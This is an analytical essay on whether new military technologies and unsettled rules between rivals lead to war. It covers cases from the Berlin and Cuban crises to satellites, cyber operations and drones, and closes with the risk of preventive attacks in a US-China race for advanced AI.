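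The rivalry was about twelve years old in November 1958, when Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. Long-range missiles were new. The Soviet Union had tested the first one in 1957, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, and Khrushchev boasted of mass production. American analysts projected hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years, and politicians spoke of a "missile gap". In September 1961 satellite photographs lowered the estimate of launchers already in place to between 10 and 25, and the true figure was probably four.

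This was a case of the hidden-weapon problem in which one side was bluffing. The bluff worked poorly, as the West stayed in Berlin even while it believed in the missile gap. Trachtenberg, however, argues that each superpower could live with the other's control of its own half of Europe, but the Soviets would not let the West make West Germany too strong and independent. On this reading, Moscow could apply pressure in Berlin, and the crisis owed more to fear of a powerful future Germany, perhaps with nuclear weapons, than to uncertainty about missile numbers.

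Better information did not immediately reduce tensions either. In October 1961 a Pentagon official announced that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's. The announcement ended Khrushchev's bluff and was probably one of his reasons for shipping medium-range missiles to Cuba the following summer.

The American and Soviet governments misread each other over Cuba. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence wrongly judged a missile deployment unlikely because it would break with past Soviet practice. Khrushchev expected to complete the deployment in secret, after which Kennedy would have to tolerate it, much as Moscow tolerated American missiles in Turkey. The two sides had no rule for which deployments abroad were acceptable. Once the crisis began, American officials thought there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops on the island. There were about 42,000, with around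 a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about and that an invasion force might have faced when it landed.

The US Navy dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had devised this signal for the occasion and explained it to Moscow, but the explanation apparently never reached the crew of the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members later disagreed about how close their captain came to firing it. Of all the incidents in these years, this one best fits the argument from unsettled rules, though the rivalry was by then sixteen years old.

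### How rules formed

The most important rule of the nuclear age, that states do not use nuclear weapons, has no general treaty behind it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald compared American decisions about nuclear use in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She found hardly any moral objection inside the government in 1945, some unease during Korea, and by Vietnam a belief among most officials that using nuclear weapons was out of the question. Eisenhower and Dulles agreed in March 1953 that the taboo "would have to be destroyed", but it grew stronger.

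Tannenwald thinks fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. But it had other reasons for restraint, including a shortage of good targets, worry about Soviet or Chinese intervention, and reluctance to make nuclear war look normal. The public's aversion may also be weaker than a taboo would be. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if they expected it to work better than a conventional one. Still, the rule was clear, and a limit of "none" is easier to keep than a limit of "some", as Schelling argued about gas.

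Written rules between the United States and the Soviet Union came after dangerous crises. During the Cuban crisis, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. That August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where an American explosion had damaged satellites the year before. The Cuban crisis may only have sped up the treaty, since talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. The treaty left out underground tests because they were the hardest to detect from abroad and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

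The Soviet and American navies did not agree on rules for another nine years. Their warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and to signal their intentions. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints. The agreement didn't end such behaviour, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. But for a quarter of a century before 1972, the two fleets had little more than the ordinary rules of navigation and their collisions did not escalate, which is some evidence against the claim that missing rules lead to war.

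Joseph Nye's 1987 article "Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes" distinguished simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, a government finds better means to the same ends, for example by building a hotline. In complex learning, it sees that its ends conflict and changes its priorities, as when it decides that avoiding nuclear war matters more than winning in Berlin. Nye looked for shared knowledge in five areas: the destructiveness of the weapons, the difficulty of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the design of deterrent forces. He found more shared knowledge in the first three areas than in the last, where the two militaries continued to think differently.

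Soviet statements give this some support. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's government told the Chinese that "the atomic bomb does not respect the class principle", a large concession for a Marxist state. Yet Georgy Malenkov, then the Soviet premier, had said in March 1954 that a new world war would destroy civilisation, and his colleagues made him take it back. So the danger was known in Moscow eight years before Cuba, and the crisis seems to have changed how much risk Soviet leaders would accept despite knowing it.

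### Why the years after 1963 were calmer

Eight confrontations stand out as times when nuclear war seemed possible: Berlin in 1948, Korea, two crises over islands near Taiwan in the 1950s, Berlin again, Cuba, the Middle East war of 1973, and the autumn of 1983. Six began before the end of 1962. If the eight had been spread at random between 1945 and 1989, the chance of at least six beginning by the end of 1962 would be about 5 percent. Adding the Middle East war of 1967 and the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 raises that chance to between 20 and 25 percent. The clustering is at best weak evidence that the early years were more dangerous, and it depends on which events one counts.

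Learning is only one explanation for the calm. Many strategists attribute it to second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The timing doesn't quite fit. American submarines with nuclear missiles began patrols in November 1960, but the Soviet Union did not have a large force that could reliably survive an attack until the later 1960s, after the calm had begun. One could reply that a smaller force was enough to deter the United States, since even in 1962 Kennedy wasn't willing to lose a few cities.

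The theory also leaves out how vulnerable nuclear forces affect the risk of conventional war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models rivals who may have reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, and compares nuclear-armed states using new data on how stable their nuclear relations were. It finds that an incentive to strike first makes conventional war much less likely. If that is right, vulnerable forces made a nuclear strike more tempting in a crisis but gave both sides a strong reason not to start a smaller war. Secure forces would then have removed the temptation to strike first but brought back some of the risk of conventional war.

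Trachtenberg's explanation is political. He quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, telling his American counterpart in late 1963 that Germany was "problem number one". In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he argues that the two sides reached an unwritten settlement that year. West Germany would stay without nuclear weapons, American troops would remain there, and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. A settlement in 1963 fits the time when the danger eased, and it explains why Berlin stayed quiet for the rest of the Cold War. It explains less about Korea or Cuba. If he is right, the danger faded because the rivals had settled their main dispute, so two states that never settle theirs couldn't count on time alone to make them safer.

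None of the explanations fully fits the crisis of October 1973. Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops on his own if the United States would not join him. The United States put its forces on alert around the world. By this time, the two superpowers had secure nuclear forces, a hotline, and a four-month-old agreement to consult each other whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. None of this prevented the confrontation, although the Soviet Union did not raise its own alert level in response and the crisis passed within about a day. The explanation based on the settlement over Germany fits best, because that settlement had never covered the Middle East.

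In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. In November, while NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without knowing it. The historian Simon Miles disagreed in 2020, arguing that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was coming.

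The rivalry was nearly forty years old in 1983, so these events can't be explained by its being new, but the equipment was new. The satellites that set off Petrov's alarm had been in full service for about a year, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. If new technology brings danger even in an old rivalry, 1983 is less of an exception than it looks.

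### States that have just acquired the bomb

Countries that built nuclear weapons later can help separate the effects of a new weapon from those of a new rivalry. India and Pakistan had been enemies for 51 years when both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near the town of Kargil, starting a war that killed about a thousand people.

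Michael Cohen explains such behaviour in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017). In his account, new nuclear weapons encourage leaders to push for changes they could not get before. They keep pushing until a crisis makes them personally afraid of imminent nuclear war, and then they become cautious. His main cases are Khrushchev, who pressed over Berlin and Cuba and then stopped, and Pervez Musharraf, who planned the Kargil operation as Pakistan's army chief and grew more restrained after a long military standoff with India in 2001–02. Reading about the danger doesn't have the same effect, which would explain why Malenkov's warning changed so little. The theory is hard to test on many leaders because historians have to infer fear from what a leader said and did, and the restraint itself can look like evidence of the fear.

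Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, looked for a similar pattern in data on militarised disputes. He measured how long each state had had nuclear weapons, and whether the target of a threat or a use of force responded in kind. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond in kind when challenged, and so were their opponents when challenged by them. Both effects reversed as states gained experience with the weapons. This is the most direct statistical support for the claim that the danger depends on how long a state has had nuclear weapons.

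However, only about ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, and most of the data on long experience with them comes from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. If those four became calmer for other reasons, such as the settlement over Germany, the calm would look like an effect of experience in the statistics. A dispute in which both sides use or threaten force is also much less serious than a war.

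China is a mixed case. Good Authority notes that its foreign policy arguably became less disruptive after its first nuclear test in 1964, although both superpowers had considered attacking China to keep it from becoming more disruptive. But Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, less than five years after the test, and that August Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson say it remains unclear whether the threat was serious.

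Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, doubt that having nuclear weapons changes as much as scholars had claimed. Earlier work had suggested that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller used methods better suited to the data and found no significant difference. An estimate in the millions usually means that the data contain almost no wars. If ordinary pairs fight on average once per thousand years of observation, and nuclear pairs have been observed for a total of 500 years, the chance of seeing no war among the nuclear pairs is 61 percent even if the bomb has no effect. Some statistical models would nevertheless estimate an enormous effect from that absence of wars. The same shortage of cases means that Bell and Miller can't rule out a real effect of moderate size.

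Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. A common explanation is that the bomb lets a weak state provoke a stronger one with less fear of retaliation. Bell and Miller think it more likely that states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons, and so get into more disputes. Their comparison doesn't directly contradict Horowitz's, since they studied whether states had the bomb and he studied how long they had had it.

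The period before a state has a working weapon may be more dangerous than the period after. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. States with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Finished weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but they made opponents more reluctant to use violence. This fits Bas and Coe's argument that the risk of attack rises while a state is still developing a weapon. States may also start such programmes because they already have dangerous enemies, and Beardsley and Asal could only partly correct for this.

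South Asia has not become as calm as Horowitz's average would suggest. In May 2025, 27 years after their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones deep into each other's territory for four days. By then, Musharraf and his Indian counterpart in the 2001–02 standoff had both died. If caution comes from a leader's own fear, as Cohen argues, a country can lose it when its leader changes, however long it has had nuclear weapons or a rival.

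## What happened while rules were unsettled in space, cyber operations and drone warfare

States launched satellites, broke into each other's networks and flew drones near each other's borders for years before they had agreed on much about any of these activities. They damaged each other's property, and some incidents came close to a military response, but none is known to have started a war by itself. If missing rules lead rivals to misread each other and fight, some of these incidents should have led to war.

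### Starfish Prime and spying from orbit

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, filled the space around the Earth with high-energy electrons. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the next day, encountered a hundred times as many of them as scientists had predicted, according to Scientific American. *Remembering Starfish Prime*, in The Space Review, reports that about two dozen satellites were working at the time. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center counted at least six satellites damaged by the test, including Telstar, Britain's first satellite and the Soviet Union's Kosmos 5.

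Three months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States damaged a Soviet satellite with a nuclear weapon. There was no rule for how the Soviet Union should treat this, and it didn't retaliate. The damage killed nobody and was plainly accidental, since most of the satellites affected were American.

James Clay Moltz, in *The Politics of Space Security*, treats the test as a critical event in a gradual process through which the superpowers learned to restrain themselves out of self-interest. He calls such radiation a "collective bad" because it harms everyone who uses space, including the state that caused it. Both superpowers still set off more nuclear explosions at high altitude that October and November, some of them during the Cuban crisis, before the Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped them in 1963. Even after giving up these tests, the United States kept the option of attacking satellites,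 and in 1964 it had nuclear-armed missiles ready on a Pacific island to destroy them.

Spying from orbit could have caused more trouble than it did. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the dispute led to the collapse of a summit in Paris. Three months later the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, though countries had not agreed where national airspace ended. Soviet diplomats proposed a ban on spying from space in 1962 but dropped it a year later.

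By then the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites and would have lost something under a ban. It had also flown Sputnik over many countries in 1957 without asking permission. The superpowers put nothing in writing until their arms control agreements of 1972, when each promised not to interfere with the satellites that the other used to check compliance. For about ten years before that, the limit was tacit in Schelling's sense, and it held. At first, though, a government that had no good way of hitting the satellites gave up little by leaving them alone.

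The Outer Space Treaty came in 1967, ten years after Sputnik. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon. It does not ban conventional anti-satellite weapons, and the Soviet Union began testing one in 1968.

Debris from anti-satellite tests is another harm that states share, and they have learned from it unevenly. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites and left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. India chose a much lower target in 2019 so that the fragments would fall sooner. Russia had half a century of experience in space when it blew up an old satellite in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. That test does not fit Moltz's account well, unless Russian leaders understood the harm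 and decided that the demonstration was worth it.

The United States promised in April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others to make the same promise, and Russia and China were among the nine that voted against it. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Using it would deliberately cause the kind of damage that the Starfish Prime test caused by accident. Russia denied the claim, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that restated the 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Even so, no state is publicly known to have used a weapon to destroy a satellite other than its own.

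### Cyber attacks without military retaliation

Officials expected cyber operations to be more dangerous. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) quotes American intelligence and military leaders, who warned Congress in 2017 of "preemptive attack and rapid escalation" because each side in a crisis would have reason to strike first. Erica Lonergan later wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that opinion had only recently begun to shift away from this view, largely because of academic research.

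Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. Iran did not respond with missiles, but American officials blamed Iran for attacks that overloaded the websites of American banks from late 2011, and for a virus that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company in August 2012. By some accounts, Washington also hoped the worm would persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz. If so, an operation that no rule covered took the place of a more violent preventive attack.

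Brandon Valeriano and his colleagues have tried to count cyber operations between rival states. They found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals from 2001 to 2011. A later version of their data lists 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Just over half were espionage, about a third were disruptions such as blocking a website, and 35 were attempts to do more serious damage. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness concluded that such operations had not been a path to escalation. Their count leaves out operations that nobody reported, but a military response would be harder to hide than the hacking that provoked it. There have been a few military responses. In May 2019, for example, Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers were working, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

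Written norms can't explain much of this restraint. States had been letting cyber attacks pass without military retaliation since well before 2015, when experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms. One of these is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, but states went on attacking infrastructure afterwards. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report on 23 December 2015, and the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum on the subject.

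People may react less strongly to a cyber attack than to other attacks that do the same harm. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on the country's infrastructure, and varied the means of attack and the harm it did. In their early account of the survey for Good Authority, 42 percent supported airstrikes in response to a cyber attack that killed thousands, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one. In their full 2019 article, they also found less support for retaliation after a cyber attack with the same effects. The respondents came from an online labour market and were not facing a real war. Even so, 42 percent is substantial support for bombing another country, so public opinion probably wouldn't stop a president who wanted to retaliate for thousands of deaths.

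*Responding to Uncertainty* argues that people are less eager to retaliate when an attack is covert and they can't be sure who carried it out, whether the weapon is software or a bomb. If that is right, cyber attacks seem milder mainly because they are usually harder to trace, rather than because they use software.

### Finding the limits by operating

Rivals may also have worked out limits in practice. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) start from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which two enemies keep within limits they have never discussed. They argue that states have settled on such a limit in cyberspace, just below the effects of an armed attack. Below that limit, a state may break into more systems, or route its operations through more countries, without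 provoking a military response. A state that crossed it would give the victim a legal claim to self-defence, and its gains probably wouldn't last.

On this view, constant operations make the limits clearer because each side sees what the other tolerates. That supports the idea that experience makes rivals safer, but it also implies that states should operate more often while the rules are unsettled. Fischerkeller and Harknett were defending an American strategy of doing so.

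Their evidence for the ceiling is fairly thin. They list three operations that caused physical damage without setting off an escalating exchange: an explosion on a Turkish pipeline in 2008, Stuxnet, and damage to a German steel mill that the German government reported in 2014. Later reporting cast doubt on whether hackers caused the pipeline explosion, and Germany never publicly named the steel mill's attacker, so it had nobody to retaliate against. In the remaining case, Stuxnet, Iran was the weaker state and had good reasons to avoid a war with the United States.

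Fischerkeller and Harknett also say the arrangement could fail if one state kept losing power to operations below the ceiling and saw no option but to break through it. This is the argument from shifting power again. The theft of one industrial design does little harm, but twenty years of theft might shift power enough that a government would fight over it. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, accepted a few months later that states could still disagree about which operations were acceptable. A critic writing for Lawfare doubts that the restraint of the first three decades will last as other crises multiply.

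### Losing a drone

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a $130 million surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike several Iranian sites and then called the attack off. He said the next day that a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyber attack instead. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) cites press reports that the target was a database Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

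The World (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump told reporters that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". An Iranian commander claimed that his forces could have hit a crewed American aircraft nearby and chose not to. If that is true, both governments treated shooting down a crewed aircraft as more serious than shooting down a drone, without any agreement to do so. But Trump also disliked wars in the Middle East, and this might have led him to cancel the strike even if Iran had shot down a crewed aircraft and the crew had survived.

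An experiment can hold these other reasons constant. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave 28 people with military experience a crisis between two invented countries, one of them an American ally. He randomly divided them into seven teams and gave each thirty minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the enemy had shot down a Predator drone. The other three read the same story, except that the aircraft was an MC-12 and its crew of four had died.

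All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two also sent forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies. One officer in this group said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. They preferred protests, threats of sanctions or a show of force, and some joked about the loss. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew.

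In the games, losing the crewed aircraft also meant losing four lives, so the players may have been reacting to the deaths rather than to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who still favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft when the pilot had survived. The players in the games, however, planned for a commander and did not have to answer to voters or face an enemy who could respond to their moves. They also all advised the same country, and a state with only a few drones might take the loss of one more seriously.

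Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits the result. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The Georgian case fits less well. A Russian fighter shot down a Georgian drone over the breakaway region of Abkhazia in April 2008, and the two countries went to war that August. They had plenty of other reasons to fight, but the shootdown was one of several incidents that made relations worse.

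Drones may also create more incidents. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because leaders see them as less risky. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that participants were more willing to shoot drones down. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports his view that leaders use drones more readily in disputes but retaliate less when they lose them.

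The risk of war depends on both the number of shootdowns and the chance that each one starts a war. Suppose that crewed flights would lead to ten shootdowns in a decade, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war would be about 18 percent. If drones caused four times as many shootdowns but cut the chance of war after each to 0.4 percent, the total would fall to about 15 percent. With six times as many, it would rise to 21 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so the wargames can't show whether drones make war less likely overall.

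### How ambiguity lets leaders back down

Leaders often retaliate because inaction would look weak, even when they would rather avoid a fight. Suppose retaliating would do a leader 3 units of harm, because it risks war, while publicly ignoring an attack would do 5, through lost reputation. The leader retaliates. If nobody can prove who carried out the attack, or if the victim can keep it secret, ignoring it might do only 1 unit of harm, so the leader lets it pass. Voters and officers also demand less revenge when an attack destroys a machine but kills nobody, which similarly makes it easier to ignore.

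States used this kind of cover long before cyber operations. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones in the Korean War, and American officials knew it. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both governments hid this to keep the war limited.

Unsettled rules can provide the same cover. A government can decide that an incident crossed no line if nobody has said where the line is. In July 2022 a cyber attack shut down many of Albania's public services. Albania blamed Iran and considered asking its NATO allies to treat it as an attack on all of them, but settled for expelling Iran's diplomats. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger its mutual defence clause, without saying how severe the attack would have to be. If NATO had published a threshold, the allies might have had to choose between confronting Iran and breaking a promise. But vagueness also lets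 attackers get away with more, and some will keep testing how much.

Uncertainty about the weapons may also make leaders more careful. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, describes a wargame in which 580 players, divided into teams, faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams learned that their nuclear command networks were vulnerable to hacking, some had a way to hack the enemy's, and others were in both situations or neither. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The larger danger came from teams that were overconfident in their ability to disable the enemy's forces and attacked those forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or let commanders decide on their own to use them, which could cause an accident later.

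Space, cyber operations and drones all passed through their unsettled years without causing a war, but they are only three cases. From these, Laplace's rule gives a one in five chance that the next such technology will cause one. That estimate assumes the cases are independent and typical, which they probably aren't. Fear of nuclear war restrained the superpowers in space, whatever they believed about satellites. Iran was much weaker than the United States in 2010 and 2019. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, written before India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, points out that nobody had yet seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

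The stakes were also limited. Unlike the hidden weapon in the earlier example, a stolen design or a lost drone does little by itself to change who would win a war. The three cases are therefore decent evidence that missing rules alone don't cause wars, but weaker evidence about a technology that a government expects to decide a war.

### When restraint breaks down

The clearest limit on what a state will tolerate is the killing of its people. In late December 2019, six months after Trump cancelled the strike on Iran, rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it, killing about 25 people. Protesters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most important generals. Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops five days later. But deaths don't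 always lead to retaliation. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 men aboard, President Nixon sent a fleet to the area but did not attack.

The effect of a cyber incident also depends on when it happens. Healey and Jervis (2020) describe four ways in which cyber conflict can calm or worsen a crisis. In fairly peaceful times, it can release pressure by giving leaders a way to act without killing people. When war seems close, the effect reverses, which they call the Escalation Inversion. Each side then has reason to disable the other's networks before its own stop working, and a break-in that officials would have ignored a year earlier looks like the start of an attack.

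Doubt about who is responsible can also be dangerous in a crisis, when officials already have a suspect in mind. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon networks, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

The worst mistake about a cyber intrusion would involve nuclear forces. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, James Acton gives three ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. It could mistake espionage for sabotage. Malware that a rival had aimed at ordinary military systems could accidentally spread to nuclear ones. Or a third party could break in, and the state could blame the rival it was already confronting. In each case, ignoring the intrusion would risk the state's ability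 to retaliate, so it would have much less reason to give its rival the benefit of the doubt.

Drones have already damaged such systems. In May 2024 Ukraine struck a Russian radar at Armavir that detects incoming nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, it launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit long-range bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) warns that such operations can affect nuclear as well as conventional forces, and says further entanglement of the two looks inevitable. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine allows for their use after an attack that threatens its ability to retaliate. But Russia knew who was responsible, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If a Chinese or American warning radar stopped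 working during a crisis over Taiwan, the government that lost it could not rule out that nuclear missiles were on their way.

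## Whether advanced AI would tempt a state to attack its rival's programme

Some governments may come to think that losing the race for advanced AI would decide their next war, which none thought about losing one satellite or drone. If American or Chinese leaders believed that AGI would let the other side dictate terms, they would have a motive for preventive attack. The targets would be the rival programme's data centres, the power stations that supply them, the chip factories or the software.

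In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think that if progress toward AGI continues, war over it is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later revision of the paper, has the same main findings.

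### What raises and lowers the temptation

In issue 430 of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the revised paper's four variables: the nature of the expected power shift, how well an attack or other preventive step would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the state that develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. In the earlier bargaining example, a large drop in power likewise caused a war when it came in one year but not when it came in four steps.

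How well an attack would work depends on how developers reach AGI. If they need enormous data centres, a few sites may be indispensable, and an attacker could hope to destroy them. Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest that states spread their data centres out, harden them and build spares. If a small team with a clever idea could reach AGI on ordinary equipment, an attacker would have few useful targets.

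The main risk of such an attack is a general war, which between the United States and China could be nuclear. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and thought that force could prevent this without a general war. It would be hard to believe that force could stop a nuclear-armed rival's programme and also avoid a general war, because an attack large enough to do the first would probably look like the start of one.

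The last variable covers demands as well as fighting. A state may expect that a stronger rival would never invade but would use its strength to extract one concession after another. If the state expects the rival to be content with becoming richer, it has much less reason to attack.

All four variables are about what leaders expect, which makes advising governments awkward. Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack. He expects most people to reply that it would be crazy not to tell them, but he says this isn't a complete answer.

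### Why a monopolist might attack

A state trying to prevent a monopoly on AGI would have to attack before AGI existed, guessing when it would arrive and what it would do. If that state was behind in AI, it might also be the weaker side. A state that already had AGI would know what its system could do and might have better cyber weapons, so it could hope to cripple a rival's programme without a war. The bargaining examples also suggest that a strong state will fight over a smaller shift in power than a weak state will.

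The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years without a preventive attack. American planners doubted that bombing would defeat the Soviet Union and feared losing western Europe. A state with AGI might expect to lose much less by sabotaging its rival's programme.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greatest danger comes in the third phase. By then the two governments could have been competing over AI for many years, although AGI would be new. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then attack to prevent a monopoly that its rival already had.

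Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give other reasons to doubt that a state would go to war to stop a rival's programme. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power for running computers. Rendall et al. still think a government might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba, if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better ones faster and faster. Disbelief would prevent an attack only until something convinced leaders that the threat was real, and they might then think they had very little time.

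### The American lead and the chip restrictions

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. Press reports in September still cited Epoch as saying that American models led by some months. Epoch's index combines scores from many tests of AI models, but it doesn't measure how much computing power each country has or how well its armed forces use AI, which matter more in a war.

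The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI is progressing. If a useful measure of AI's abilities doubles every year, a country seven months ahead has about 1.5 times its rival's ability. If the measure doubles every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the same lead means 128 times the ability. A government can treat the gap as an ordinary commercial lead if it expects the slower rate, but may see it as the difference between safety and defeat if it expects the faster one.

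The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 to keep the gap between the two countries from closing, though it has sometimes loosened the rules. The US chip restrictions of 16 November 2026 have the same purpose.

If such restrictions work, American leaders have less reason to fear that China will overtake them, and so less reason to attack. But Chinese leaders have more reason to attack, because they have more reason to expect a widening gap. In the earlier example, a laggard with a 40 percent chance of winning went to war if it expected that chance to fall by more than about eight percentage points. Restrictions that turned an expected fall of five points into one of ten would therefore lead it to attack. But each side lost only 1 unit by fighting in that example, and when the loss was 5 units the laggard never attacked, however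 large the expected fall. Nuclear weapons probably put the United States and China closer to the second case.

American restrictions on chip sales to China are less likely to provoke an attack than the oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Without oil, Japan's fleet would soon have been unable to sail. The chip restrictions threaten China's future position more than its present strength. Its armed forces can still use their ships and missiles without the best American chips, and Chinese companies make chips of their own.

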